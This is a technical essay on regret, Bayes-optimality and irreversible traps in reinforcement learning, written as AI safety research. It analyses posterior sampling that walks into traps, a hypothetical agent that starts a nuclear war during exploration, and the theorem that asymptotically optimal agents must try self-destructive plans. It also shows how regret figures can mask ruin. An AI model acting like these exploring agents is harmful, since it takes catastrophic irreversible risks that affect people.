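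For infinite classes, *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) proves the equality when the class is compact (roughly, it is bounded and contains all its limit points) and each policy's regret is bounded and changes continuously with the environment. The proof also assumes a finite horizon, but for a finite class the result extends to discounted reward, because steps far enough in the future carry almost no weight and cutting them off barely changes either side of the equation.

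Although the theorem equates two numbers, a policy that is Bayes-optimal for the least favourable prior can still have high worst-case regret. At p = 1/2 without "stay", every policy has a Bayesian regret of 1/2, so always pressing A is Bayes-optimal, yet its worst-case regret is 1. Only a fair coin toss achieves 1/2 in both worlds. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn about this and note that the best worst-case policy may have to be a mixture of several Bayes-optimal ones.

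They also looked for least favourable priors numerically. For two levers and γ = 0.9, the worst prior they found is symmetric between the levers and covers all possible payoff rates, with slightly more weight near 0 and 1. The worst prior changes with γ and the number of levers. In tests with 16 randomly generated decision processes, the policy built for the worst case had much lower worst-case Bayesian regret than the policy that was optimal for a uniform prior, so a uniform prior is not necessarily a cautious choice.

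The least favourable prior can also change as the horizon grows, which explains how Bayesian regret can go to 0 under every fixed prior while worst-case regret doesn't. In the earlier example, the right-hand lever pays only after k pulls. If γ = 0.9999 and k is either 2,877 or one billion, each with probability 1/2, the best plan is to pull the right lever 2,877 times and then switch to the left one if the right one still pays nothing. The Bayesian regret of this plan is about 0.06. If γ goes to 1 with those two values of k fixed, the regret goes to 0. But for each new γ, another prior with larger values of k gives a regret of 0.06 again. In the two-button problem, the prior p = 1/2 is least favourable at every horizon, and the regret under it never falls.

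### Between the average and the worst case

A designer may find the average too forgiving of rare disasters and the worst case too cautious. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, lies between the two. It is the mean loss over the worst 1−α share of cases, where α is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, use the standard formula for a loss L,

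CVaR_α(L) = min over t of { t + E[max(L−t, 0)] / (1−α) }

At α = 0, the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of regret is its mean under the prior, which is the Bayesian regret. In a finite class with a prior that gives every environment positive probability, CVaR equals the worst-case regret once 1−α is no larger than the probability of the worst environment.

With p = 0.7 and s = 0.6, pressing A leads to a regret of 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest. The CVaR at α is the mean regret over the worst 1−α of cases. At α = 0.5, the worst half includes all the cases with regret, so the CVaR of pressing A is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. In general it is 0.3/(1−α), up to a maximum of 1. The CVaR of staying is always 0.4. The two are equal at α = 0.25, so an agent that averages regret over more than the worst 75% of cases presses A, and one that averages over a smaller share stays. At p = 0.99, the switch comes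 at the worst 2.5%. Whoever chooses α therefore decides how much a small chance of ruin counts.

Anyone using CVaR also has to decide what counts as a case. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) computes the expected return in each environment, then averages over the worst environments under the agent's beliefs. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also counts chance events within each environment. This choice can change which action is better, even with only two buttons. Suppose "stay" is removed, p is still 0.7 and α is 0.5. If the cases are environments, a fair coin toss between the buttons has an expected regret of 0.5 in both, so its CVaR is 0.5, which is better than the 0.6 for pressing A. If the cases are outcomes, half of all tosses end in hell, so the CVaR of the toss is 1 and pressing A, still at 0.6, is better.

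Using CVaR doesn't remove the lower bound either. *Instantiating Bayesian CVaR lower bounds in Interactive Decision Making Problems* (2026) notes that CVaR is never below the mean, so any lower bound on Bayesian regret, such as min(p, 1−p), is also a lower bound on CVaR. *Lower bounds for Bayesian CVaR in interactive problems with local differential privacy* (2026) gives a general method for finding such bounds under a fixed prior.

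Bongole and colleagues also show how the probability of a disaster bounds CVaR. If regret is at least r with probability d, its CVaR is at least r·min(1, d/(1−α)). On the scale used here, if regret exceeds some level B with probability at most d, its CVaR is at most B + d/(1−α). At α = 0.99, a one-in-a-thousand chance of total ruin therefore adds at most 0.1 to CVaR. To keep the mean over the worst 1% of cases low, an agent must make ruin much rarer than 1%.

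Their main result concerns K episodes of H steps each, under the prior that is worst for the agent. They obtain the upper bound from an existing algorithm that doesn't use a prior. With high probability its regret stays below the same threshold in every decision process of the class, so it also stays below it under every prior. When K is large, the CVaR of total regret is at most of order H√(SAK)·log(1/(1−α)), up to other logarithmic factors. The lower bound, for α above 3/4, is the smaller of (H−1)K/8 and

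((H−1)/(2√6))·√(AK·log(1/(4(1−α)))).

For a fixed number of states, the two bounds grow at the same rate in H, A and K, up to logarithmic factors, and their dependence on α differs by a factor of √log(1/(1−α)). Both bounds go to 0 per step as the number of episodes grows, so regret per step does too, even in the worst cases under the worst prior. But the upper bound has large constants. With 3 states, 2 actions, 100 steps per episode and α = 0.99, the bound falls below the trivial limit of 1 per step only after more than 20 billion episodes.

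All of this relies on resets between episodes. The lower bound comes from a problem much like the two-button problem, in which the first action of an episode leads to a good or bad state and the agent stays there until the episode ends. One action is slightly more likely to reach the good state, and the agent can try again to find it in each episode. With K = 1, there is only one episode, so the bad state is permanent. For two actions and α of at least 0.8, the lower bound is then (H−1)/8, or about 1/8 per step, however long the episode lasts.

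## Unavoidable regret and the mistakes of a particular algorithm

High Bayesian regret could mean that the agent's problem is hard, or that its algorithm is bad. We can tell which by comparing the agent's policy with both the Bayes-optimal policy and the fully informed one.

### Splitting the regret

Write V(π, ζ) for the average of V(π, μ) under the prior ζ, and V⋆(ζ) for the highest average any policy reaches, which is the Bayes-optimal policy's. Adding and subtracting V⋆(ζ) in the formula for Bayesian regret gives

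Bayesian regret of π = [Σ ζ(μ)V⋆(μ) − V⋆(ζ)] + [V⋆(ζ) − V(π, ζ)].

The first bracket is the unavoidable regret, which even the Bayes-optimal policy has. It does not contain π. The second bracket is the shortfall of π, the expected reward it loses by not being Bayes-optimal. Neither bracket can be negative.

In the two-button problem with p = 0.7 and s = 0.6, the unavoidable regret is 0.3. Pressing A has no shortfall. Staying forever has a shortfall of 0.1, tossing a coin 0.2, and pressing B 0.4.

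Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, call the unavoidable part the minimum Bayesian regret and treat it as a measure of the problem's difficulty. Any algorithm's Bayesian regret is an upper bound on this minimum, and they use posterior sampling to get such a bound. With traps, a bound of this kind can be very loose, as an example below shows.

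The same split appears in work on goal misgeneralization, where a trained agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a mouse that trains in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves that a policy's expected regret over a distribution of such mazes is its shortfall from the best policy for that distribution plus the "irreducible" regret that even the best policy has. If the agent can see which maze it is in, a single policy can be optimal in all of them, so the irreducible regret is 0. If it can't, and two mazes have no optimal policy in common, every policy has some regret on a mixture of the two, as in the two-button problem.

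Irreducible regret also weakens the guarantee proved for policies that minimise worst-case regret. Such a policy can do worse than the best policy for the situations the agent actually meets. The gap is at most the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the irreducible regret in those situations, plus any optimisation error. The two buttons with s = 0.6 reach this bound. At p = 0.99, the cautious agent from the previous section stays and has a regret of 0.4, of which only 0.01 is irreducible, so its shortfall is 0.39.

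### The value of knowing in advance

Decision theorists call the unavoidable regret the expected value of perfect information, the amount by which expected reward would rise if the agent learned which environment it was in before acting. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* credits the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer and gives the formula as the average, over states of the world, of the best utility in each state, minus the best average utility of any single action. With environments as the states and policies as the actions, this is the first bracket above.

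In the two-button problem, the value of perfect information is

1 − max(p, 1−p, s).

This is another way of writing the previous section's floor on Bayesian regret, min(p, 1−p, 1−s). It is also the most reward the agent should be willing to give up to learn which button is good. At p = 0.7 and s = 0.6, that is 0.3.

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) applies these ideas to public health, for example to a model of how many strokes a city would avoid by cutting traffic pollution. It distinguishes the value of perfect information from the value of a specific dataset, which is usually lower. Suppose the agent can read a label that shows the good button with probability 0.9, but only once. It should then press the button shown, for an expected reward of 0.9, so the label is worth 0.2. If the label is right with probability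 only 0.6, it is worth nothing, because the agent would press A whatever the label showed. Even when the label shows B, world X still has a probability of 0.61, which is just enough to make pressing A better than staying.

The unavoidable regret accounts for the information a learning agent can collect by itself. Telling the bird in advance which lever is best would save it only the reward it loses while trying levers, and that loss goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. Knowing the right button is worth 0.3 at every horizon, because the agent cannot safely find it out.

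### Where one hypothesis ends and another begins

In the comments on the 2018 research programme, Kosoy points out that traps depend on how we divide uncertainty into hypotheses. So far the agent has had two hypotheses, X with probability 0.7 and Y with probability 0.3. Suppose instead there is a single environment, in which a hidden coin picks the good button, which is A with probability 0.7.

For any policy, every history has the same probability as before. Pressing A is still best and still earns 0.7 on average. But the best policy for the single environment can't depend on how the coin fell, so the best achievable value falls from 1 to 0.7, and the regret of pressing A falls from 0.3 to 0.

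| Choice (s = 0.6) | Expected reward | Chance of hell | Regret with two hypotheses | Regret with one hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press A | 0.7 | 30% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Press B | 0.3 | 70% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Stay forever | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Each policy's regret falls by 0.3, which is all of the unavoidable regret, leaving only its shortfall. Kosoy's example has a fair coin and no option to stay, so both buttons have a long-run value of 1/2 and, by definition, neither is a trap. With the 0.7 coin, B is still a trap because pressing it lowers the long-run value from 0.7 to 0.3, but A isn't, even though it leads to hell 30% of the time.

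Merging hypotheses can never raise the unavoidable regret, because the informed policy then has to use one plan for the whole merged group. Splitting them can raise it, even where no mistake is permanent. Suppose two levers each give a reward on half of all pulls, independently. If the only hypothesis is that the levers have these odds, pulling either one has no regret. But if every possible sequence of outcomes is a separate hypothesis, the informed policy knows in advance which lever will give a reward on each pull. It misses a reward only when neither lever would give one, so it averages 0.75 per step. Any real agent averages 0.5, so its regret per step is 0.25 at every horizon.

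This problem also arises in research on levers whose odds change over time. *Non-Stationary Latent Auto-Regressive Bandits* (2024) calls comparison with the usual benchmark unfair because the benchmark uses a hidden random quantity at each step, so an agent that knows every parameter of the environment can still pick the wrong action. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) shows that under a similar benchmark, an optimal agent's regret can grow in proportion to time even when the odds hardly change.

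Kosoy also sees a use for this freedom. Some divisions separate what an agent can learn from what it can't. For example, suppose that in the two-button problem without "stay", the good button opens a room with two levers. One lever gives 1 on every pull and the other gives 0, and either is equally likely to be the good one. There are four possible environments. If each is its own hypothesis, the unavoidable regret approaches 0.3 as γ approaches 1, because of the buttons. Suppose instead that which button is good is random within each environment, and only the lever is a hypothesis. The agent presses A and, if it gets into the room, learns from one pull which lever is good. Its regret goes to 0, so this version of the prior is learnable. We can then study how fast the agent learns about the levers, although it can never safely learn about the buttons.

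A regret figure by itself is therefore a poor measure of safety. Someone who puts every hazard inside the environment can truthfully report a regret of 0 for an agent that ends up in hell 30% of the time. An agent that stays forever never ends up there, yet has positive regret under both divisions. The shortfall doesn't depend on the division, but it measures how well the agent acts on its beliefs. It doesn't measure safety, since it is 0 for pressing A. A safety claim should also give the probability of ending in a trap state, such as hell, because that probability doesn't depend on how we divide the hypotheses.

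### Two algorithms under one prior

The split is most useful for comparing algorithms that start from the same beliefs. Suppose there is only one button. With probability 0.95 it is a trap, and pressing it leads to reward 0 forever. Otherwise, pressing it leads to reward 1 forever. Waiting gives a reward of 0.6 per step in both worlds, so the agent learns nothing by waiting.

Waiting forever is Bayes-optimal. It earns 0.6, while pressing earns 0.05 on average, and pressing later is no better than pressing now. An informed agent would wait in the trap world and press in the good one, for an average of 0.95·0.6 + 0.05·1 = 0.62. The unavoidable regret is therefore 0.62 − 0.6 = 0.02.

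In each epoch (the time from one draw to the next), posterior sampling has a 5% chance of drawing the good world and pressing the button. Otherwise it waits, which reveals nothing, so its beliefs are the same at the next draw. The chance that it hasn't pressed the button after n epochs is 0.95ⁿ, which is 49% after 14 epochs and 0.6% after 100, so if the button is a trap, the agent almost surely ends up in it.

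To find the regret, let w be the expected share of the total discounted weight that falls before the press. In the trap world, the agent loses 0.6 per unit of weight after the press. In the good world, it loses 0.4 per unit of weight before the press. So

Bayesian regret = 0.95·0.6·(1−w) + 0.05·0.4·w = 0.57 − 0.55w.

If each epoch lasts m steps, then w = 0.95(1−γᵐ)/(1−0.95γᵐ). For any fixed m, w goes to 0 as γ approaches 1, so the Bayesian regret approaches 0.57. Unavoidable regret accounts for 0.02 of this, and the algorithm's shortfall accounts for the other 0.55. With epochs of 100 steps, the regret is 0.06 at γ = 0.99, 0.48 at γ = 0.9999 and 0.57 at γ = 0.999999. A longer horizon increases the regret because it gives the agent more chances to draw the wrong hypothesis.

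Drawing less often reduces regret. An agent that draws one hypothesis and keeps it for life has a regret of only 0.0475, but in ordinary problems it could never correct a bad draw.

The same 5% chance helps when mistakes are reversible. Suppose that in the trap world, pressing gives reward 0 for only one epoch and then returns the agent to the start. At γ = 0.9999, trying the button once loses about 0.006 on average and gains about 0.02, because the button might be the good one, so waiting forever is no longer Bayes-optimal. Posterior sampling presses after about 20 epochs on average, learns which world it is in and acts correctly from then on, so its regret goes to 0.

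### The nuclear-war example

Kosoy and a commenter named Jessica discussed a similar case in the comments on the 2018 programme. Kosoy had argued that posterior sampling is more than trial and error, because an agent that already knows an action is bad doesn't need to try it. Jessica agreed, but only for an agent that is certain. Suppose the agent gives a 5% probability to a world where nuclear war is good, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technology for a long time. The agent would then start a nuclear war with 5% probability in every learning epoch.

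Kosoy replied that the agent would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis first, or make it much less probable. The agent's initial policy favours the more likely hypothesis, that war is bad, so the agent loses value much faster if the pro-war hypothesis is true. Once the agent has dropped that hypothesis, it has no reason to start a war. Kosoy suggested perhaps formalising this as a search for a fixed point, a set of beliefs that the procedure leaves unchanged.

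In the one-button problem, this delays the press but doesn't prevent it. If the initial policy is to wait, its regret is 0 in the trap world and 0.4 in the good world. Suppose the agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by e^(−10·regret) and rescales. The probability of the good world falls from 5% to about 0.1%, so posterior sampling takes about a thousand epochs on average to press the button, instead of twenty. To avoid ever pressing it, the agent would have to drop the good-world hypothesis altogether, without any evidence against it.

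The reply also depends on the initial policy. Suppose waiting pays 0.9 and the good world has probability 0.55. An agent that draws a hypothesis once and acts on it presses the button with probability 0.55. That policy has a regret of 0.045 in the good world and about 0.5 in the trap world. By Kosoy's reasoning, the agent should discard the trap hypothesis. It then presses the button, for an expected reward of 0.55 instead of 0.9. Starting from the Bayes-optimal policy would avoid this, and in the same discussion Kosoy tentatively proposed a formula that starts from a nearly Bayes-optimal policy. But the agent then has to compute that policy before it can adjust its beliefs.

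Jessica expected a roughly Bayesian agent to have a good chance of avoiding very bad outcomes by using what it knows, but doubted that any asymptotically optimal algorithm could be useful and still avoid them. The figures of 0.02 and 0.57 support this view for plain posterior sampling. Kosoy later changed the algorithm to hand risky decisions to an advisor, as a later section describes.

### Why Bayes-optimal play is hard to compute

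Posterior sampling is popular partly because it takes little computation. It solves one hypothesis at a time, as if that hypothesis were certain. A Bayes-optimal agent has to plan for everything it might learn and how it would act on that information. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are about a trillion possible histories after 20 steps.

A prior over environments turns the agent's problem into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent can't fully see the true state. Here, the hidden part is which environment the agent is in. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, call this a hidden mixture. They cite the classic result that finding the best policy for a POMDP over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve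 with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Over an infinite discounted horizon, the exact problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can always determine whether some policy reaches a given value. Ignoring the distant future loses little reward and makes the problem finite, but it is still hard.

The problem is somewhat easier if the environments are deterministic. Under a fixed deterministic policy, each of N hypotheses leads to exactly one history, so the policy only has to cover N histories and a computer can check it quickly. Bovy and colleagues note that a hidden mixture of deterministic POMDPs is itself a deterministic POMDP, and that planning for these is NP-complete. No one knows a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

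The difficulty can be seen in an example where an agent sets each switch in a row up or down, in order and without going back. Under each hypothesis, the agent goes to heaven as soon as it makes any one of three settings, such as "switch 2 up, switch 5 down or switch 9 up", and goes to hell if it reaches the end of the row without making any of them. Any single hypothesis is trivial to satisfy, because one correct switch is enough. But under N equally likely hypotheses, the Bayes-optimal policy has to satisfy as many as possible with one sequence of settings. Deciding whether some sequence satisfies all of them is 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem.

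The Bayes-optimal reward approaches 1 as γ approaches 1 if such a sequence exists, and is at most 1−1/N otherwise. So even an approximation with an error well below 1/N would solve 3SAT. Kosoy's note *Computational complexity of RL with traps* reports that with traps, the problem is NP-hard even in the deterministic case, and that the achievable accuracy has a limit of at least order 1/N. For this machine, the limit is much worse. By a theorem of Johan Håstad, no fast algorithm can guarantee an error much below 1/8, however many hypotheses there are, unless every NP problem has a fast algorithm. Setting the switches at random already has an expected error of at most 1/8.

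The informed agent always gets to heaven in this machine, so the unavoidable regret is 1 minus the Bayes-optimal reward and is just as hard to compute. In general, then, we can define the split between unavoidable regret and shortfall exactly and still be unable to compute them. The hypotheses also form a learnable class only if one sequence satisfies them all, which agrees with another of Kosoy's observations, that it is NP-hard even to check whether a given prior is learnable.

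Switching to the worst-case criterion doesn't avoid the difficulty. Brice and Chatterjee (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, prove that finding the policy with the best worst-case reward over n POMDPs is also PSPACE-complete. The agent may have to randomise, but a mixture of at most n deterministic policies is always enough. Bovy and colleagues show that the worst-case problem is PSPACE-hard even when the agent is unsure only about which label goes with which state. An agent that can see the state and knows how the process works can find the best policy quickly.

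Without traps, an agent can avoid most of this computation. The regret of posterior sampling goes to 0 in suitable classes, so it becomes almost Bayes-optimal without planning through its own future beliefs. Kosoy notes that for a prior given as an explicit list of decision processes, the running time is polynomial in the problem size, although in practice this covers only a few small processes.

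### Approximating the Bayes-optimal policy

An agent that can't compute the Bayes-optimal policy can still try to get almost as much reward as that policy would. Kosoy would like an algorithm that guarantees a minimum reward relative to the Bayes-optimal policy, and a proof that no fast algorithm can do much better. The algorithm should also learn almost as well as possible when there are no traps, and lose only a little when the traps are small.

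One of Kosoy's proposals, the "expanding safety envelope", makes the problem easier by attaching a list of safe actions to each hypothesis. The agent first explores using only actions that are safe under every hypothesis. Its observations may rule out some hypotheses, and more actions may then be safe under all the remaining ones. The agent repeats the process with the longer list. In the problem with two buttons and a label, the agent reads the label before pressing a button. In the one-button problem, the list never gets longer, so the agent waits. Checking in advance whether this procedure will find an optimal policy takes only polynomial time, unlike checking whether an arbitrary prior is learnable.

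A more ambitious sketch is the metacognitive agent, which also learns about its own beliefs. It starts with a prior that may be unlearnable but lets it quickly calculate how likely each next observation is after any history. The agent treats this prior as a program it can run and looks for simpler descriptions of what the program does, which Kosoy calls metahypotheses. An example is a small set of rules that marks certain actions as safe, together with the claim that those actions cause no long-term loss.

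The agent first learns which simpler descriptions fit by running its prior as a simulator, where entering a trap does no harm. It then uses a description that fits to choose real actions, balancing exploration against reward as usual. This replaces intractable planning under the full prior with easier planning under a coarser description. The agent may miss the Bayes-optimal policy if no simple description captures it.

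In the simplest version, the agent does all its simulation before it acts. In a more realistic version, it keeps simulating as it acts, starting from its current beliefs. If those beliefs ever allow a useful simple description, the agent can use it, and Kosoy calls the resulting guarantee "opportunistic". For example, an agent in front of the two buttons might at first find only that staying is safe. If a readable label later appears, the agent can work out by simulation that reading is safe and that many readings reveal the good button, and then read the real label before it presses anything. Kosoy presents the idea as a simplified model and gives no proved bound on how far such an agent falls short of the Bayes-optimal policy.

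## How discounting decides what counts as a trap

Regret depends on the discount factor as well as the prior. The designer chooses both before the agent acts, and either choice can make a trap look harmless.

Theorists seldom defend a particular γ. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) says that discounting at a constant rate was historically motivated by practical concerns, such as allowing precise theorems. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* suggests another motive through the example of a bird that doesn't know when it will die. If the bird survives each step with probability γ, it is alive at step n with probability γⁿ, so discounting weights each reward by the chance that the bird is alive to collect it. On this reading, γ is a factual claim about lifespans, which may be wrong, and discounting leaves out any harm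 that continues after the bird dies.

### Temporary losses

A mistake that cuts the reward from 1 to 0 for D steps and has no later effect reduces the normalized discounted return by 1−γᴰ. A permanent loss that begins only after D steps reduces it by the remaining weight, γᴰ.

| Loss | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 100 steps | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
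| 1,000 steps | almost 1 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Permanent, starting now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Permanent, starting after 500 steps | 0.007 | 0.61 | 0.95 |

At γ = 0.99, the loss from a stoppage of 1,000 steps is almost as large as the loss from ruin that starts at once, and about 150 times the loss from ruin that starts after 500 steps. The definition of a trap uses the limit as γ approaches 1 because the loss from any stoppage of fixed length then goes to 0, while the loss from permanent ruin goes to 1 no matter how late it starts.

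Kosoy's general measure of the loss a reversible mistake can cause is the fastest rate at which the best value of any state changes with the discount factor, over all discount factors between γ and 1. Multiplying this rate by 1−γ gives an approximate upper bound on the loss. In a state where the agent must wait D steps for a reward of 1 per step, the best value is γᴰ, which changes at a rate of at most D, so the bound is D(1−γ). For 100 steps at γ = 0.9999, the bound is 0.01, almost exactly the true loss.

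Letting γ approach 1 makes a temporary loss negligible only if its length, D, stays fixed. Losing all reward for the whole planning horizon, 1/(1−γ) steps, adds about 0.63 to regret at every γ close to 1. Suppose the wrong button in the two-button problem stops all reward for D steps and then returns the agent to the start, and the class contains a version of both worlds for every D. The class is learnable, because in each environment the agent can press a button, wait for the stoppage to end if it chose wrongly, and then press the other one. But at any given γ, some stoppages are so long that they are nearly as bad as permanent ones, and no policy can guarantee a regret much below 1/2.

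At a fixed discount factor γ, no sharp line separates traps from other serious mistakes. Kosoy accepts this and says that a trap is then an action that loses a substantial fraction of the value. Whoever applies this definition has to choose what fraction counts as substantial.

Kosoy also gives a reason to prefer the fuzzier notion. If the world ends in the same state whatever the agent does, as physics may imply, the limit puts all the weight on that state. Every action then has the same long-run value, and nothing counts as a trap. Suppose the two-button problem ends after a million steps, with a reward of 0 from then on. The loss from pressing the wrong button is practically 1 at γ = 0.9999, about 0.63 at γ = 0.999999 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99999999. The unavoidable loss at the end should not count as a trap, but it also stops the avoidable loss over the first million steps from counting as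 one. Kosoy compares the limit to the study of running times in computer science, where researchers start with how an algorithm scales but ultimately care about particular inputs.

### Delayed traps

A short horizon can make it optimal to enter a trap. Suppose an operator can run a machine at normal speed for a reward of 0.9 per step, or overload it for a reward of 1 per step until it breaks permanently after 500 steps. Overloading is worth 1−γ⁵⁰⁰. At γ = 0.99 this is 0.993, so an operator who knows all of this will still overload the machine and have a regret of 0, while one who never overloads it has a regret of 0.093. At γ = 0.999 overloading is worth 0.39, so the operator who overloads the machine has a regret of 0.51 and the one who never does has none.

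The best choice changes at γ ≈ 0.9954, a horizon of about 220 steps. Every finite decision process has a threshold of this kind, above which the set of optimal actions no longer changes. Kosoy's regret bound requires γ to be above the threshold of every hypothesis. This is restrictive because the threshold depends on how long harm can take to appear. If the machine took 5,000 steps to break, the threshold would be about 0.9995.

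Leike and colleagues warn about the same problem. Their agent chooses actions by discounted reward, but they measure its regret without discounting. They point out that if the agent can't recover from mistakes, even the policy with the highest discounted reward can have regret that grows in proportion to time. Over 10,000 steps, the best plan is to run the machine normally and overload it for the last 500, which earns 9,050. The policy that is optimal at γ = 0.99 overloads it immediately and earns 500.

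Uncertainty about which action is the trap makes a regret figure harder still to interpret. Suppose both buttons in the two-button problem pay 1 per step for 500 steps, after which the wrong one pays 0 forever. The class is as unlearnable as before, since the agent has made its choice long before it sees a difference. But tossing a coin now has a worst-case regret of only γ⁵⁰⁰/2, or 0.003 at γ = 0.99. Under a prior that gives world X a probability of 0.7, pressing A has a Bayesian regret of 0.3·γ⁵⁰⁰:

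- 0.002 at γ = 0.99
- 0.18 at γ = 0.999
- 0.29 at γ = 0.9999

If the harm began at once, a Bayesian regret of 0.002 would require the designer to be 99.8% sure of the right button. Here the designer is only 70% sure, and the regret is that low because the horizon is short compared with the delay before the harm starts. A claim of low regret therefore means little without the horizon and some idea of how late the harm could start.

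### A longer horizon or a longer wait

Many theorems about learning instead keep γ fixed and let time go to infinity. Asymptotic optimality, for example, concerns the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best still available from its current position. The strong form requires this gap to go to 0 with probability 1 in every environment of the class, while the weak form requires this only of the gap's average over time.

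In the two-button problem with a safe option that pays 0.6, this standard ranks agents perversely. An agent that takes the safe option forever fails, because it always earns about 0.4 less than the right button would give. An agent that presses a random button on the first step passes in both worlds, even if it lands in hell, because it can do no better from there. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps.

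Learnability also allows a different policy for each γ, which matters when there are traps. In the earlier problem with an unreliable label, the agent succeeds by reading the label more often when its horizon is longer. A single policy for all horizons can't do this. It earns nothing if it never presses a button, and if it ever does press one, an unlucky run of labels could have led it to press the same button in the other world. So in at least one world it has some fixed probability of ending in hell, and its regret never falls below that probability as γ approaches 1.

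### When good behaviour in the long run implies low regret

Leike and colleagues show that if an agent's expected gap goes to 0 over time, its undiscounted regret per step also goes to 0, provided the environment is recoverable and the discounting meets three requirements. Every step must have positive weight, the weights must fall steadily, and the effective horizon (the number of steps that carry nearly all the remaining weight) must grow more slowly than time.

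Each requirement rules out one failure. An agent can do anything on a step with zero weight. If the weights rise and fall, it can incur its losses on steps with low weight. If the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, the agent may repeatedly spend a constant fraction of its life exploring.

Discounting by a constant factor γ meets all three requirements, but it makes recoverability very hard to satisfy, because recoverability requires the loss from past mistakes to go to 0 as time passes. Suppose an agent can always reach a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, but past mistakes may have left it up to ten steps away. At γ = 0.99, an agent ten steps away loses about 0.10 in normalized value by the time it gets back, no matter how long it has been running. The environment is therefore not recoverable, although nothing in it is permanent.

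The remedy is a horizon that grows over time. Leike and colleagues suggest giving step t the weight e^(−√t)/√t. The loss from the same ten-step detour is then about 0.39 at step 100, 0.05 at step 10,000 and 0.005 at step 1,000,000. With a growing horizon, every finite process in which the agent can always get back is recoverable, even if the agent sees the state only partially. In effect, the agent approaches the limit γ→1 within its own lifetime. This doesn't help in the two-button problem, where the agent loses everything whenever it presses the wrong button.

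Low regret does not imply asymptotic optimality either. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, and the agent pulls the bad lever only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In a million steps it makes 20 bad pulls and loses a total reward of 20. But at a fixed γ, the gap between the optimal discounted value and the agent's is at least 1−γ on each of those steps, so the gap does not converge to 0.

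### Why an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, proves that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated, assuming the real environment doesn't bring the agent close to maximal reward forever. The proof constructs a tempting alternative world.

Suppose the agent carries out some computable plan exactly four times in a recognisable situation that keeps recurring. A second environment behaves exactly like the real one until the fifth attempt, and then gives maximal reward forever. The agent never makes that attempt, so its experience is the same in both environments. In the second, it is repeatedly one attempt away from perfect reward, so its gap does not go to 0. But the second environment is computable, so the agent has to be asymptotically optimal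 there too, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any other finite number of attempts, so the agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often in every such situation.

Suppose a plan destroys the agent with probability at least 0.01 each time the agent tries it, and the opportunity keeps recurring. The chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, and it goes to 0 as the attempts continue. The agent can avoid destruction only if the opportunities stop. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents the theorem is slightly weaker, since opportunities may continue if they become rare enough. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to try.

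Cohen, Catt and Hutter also ran three such agents, one of them based on posterior sampling, in simulated 10×10 grids. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. All three explored until they fell into traps. An agent that left its exploration to a mentor who knew where the traps were did better. The agents could plan only six steps ahead, so the experiment illustrates the theorem rather than testing it.

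The theorem depends on requiring success in every computable world. In the discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal*, an online post about the paper, one commenter objected that the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so a real agent needn't explore so exhaustively. Cohen replied that more realistic uncertainty still forces a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. Rohin Shah agreed with the theorem but argued that some exploration is safe, as when a person tries a new food without knowing whether they will like it but confident that it won't kill them. This seems right. In the label example, too, the agent knows that reading is harmless before it knows what the label will show. The theorem rules out a standard of success, but it still allows careful exploration by an agent that gives up that standard.

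Wei Dai asked why the paper didn't recommend Bayes-optimality. Cohen answered that a Bayes-optimal agent handles the trade-off better but isn't guaranteed to explore the right amount, because how much it explores depends entirely on its prior.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) replace asymptotic optimality with a comparison to trusted mentors. Their agent eventually does about as well as the best mentor on almost all steps. The comparison still starts from the agent's current position, so an agent already in a trap could match the best mentor. They prove safety in a separate theorem.

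Their guarantee also keeps γ fixed, and it takes effect much more slowly when γ is closer to 1, which gives the agent a longer horizon. At step t, the agent hands control to a mentor with probability t^(−1/3), for a period of ln t/(6(1−γ)) steps. After a million steps at γ = 0.99, these periods last about 230 steps and take up about 70% of the agent's time. The mentor's share falls below half after roughly 22 million steps at γ = 0.99, but only after about 160 trillion steps at γ = 0.9999.

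## How much depends on the prior when mistakes are permanent

In the one-button problem, a single probability in the prior decides whether a Bayes-optimal agent ever presses the button.

### When an untested action is worth trying

Let ε be the probability that the button is a trap, which gives reward 0 forever instead of 1, and let s be the safe reward per step from waiting.

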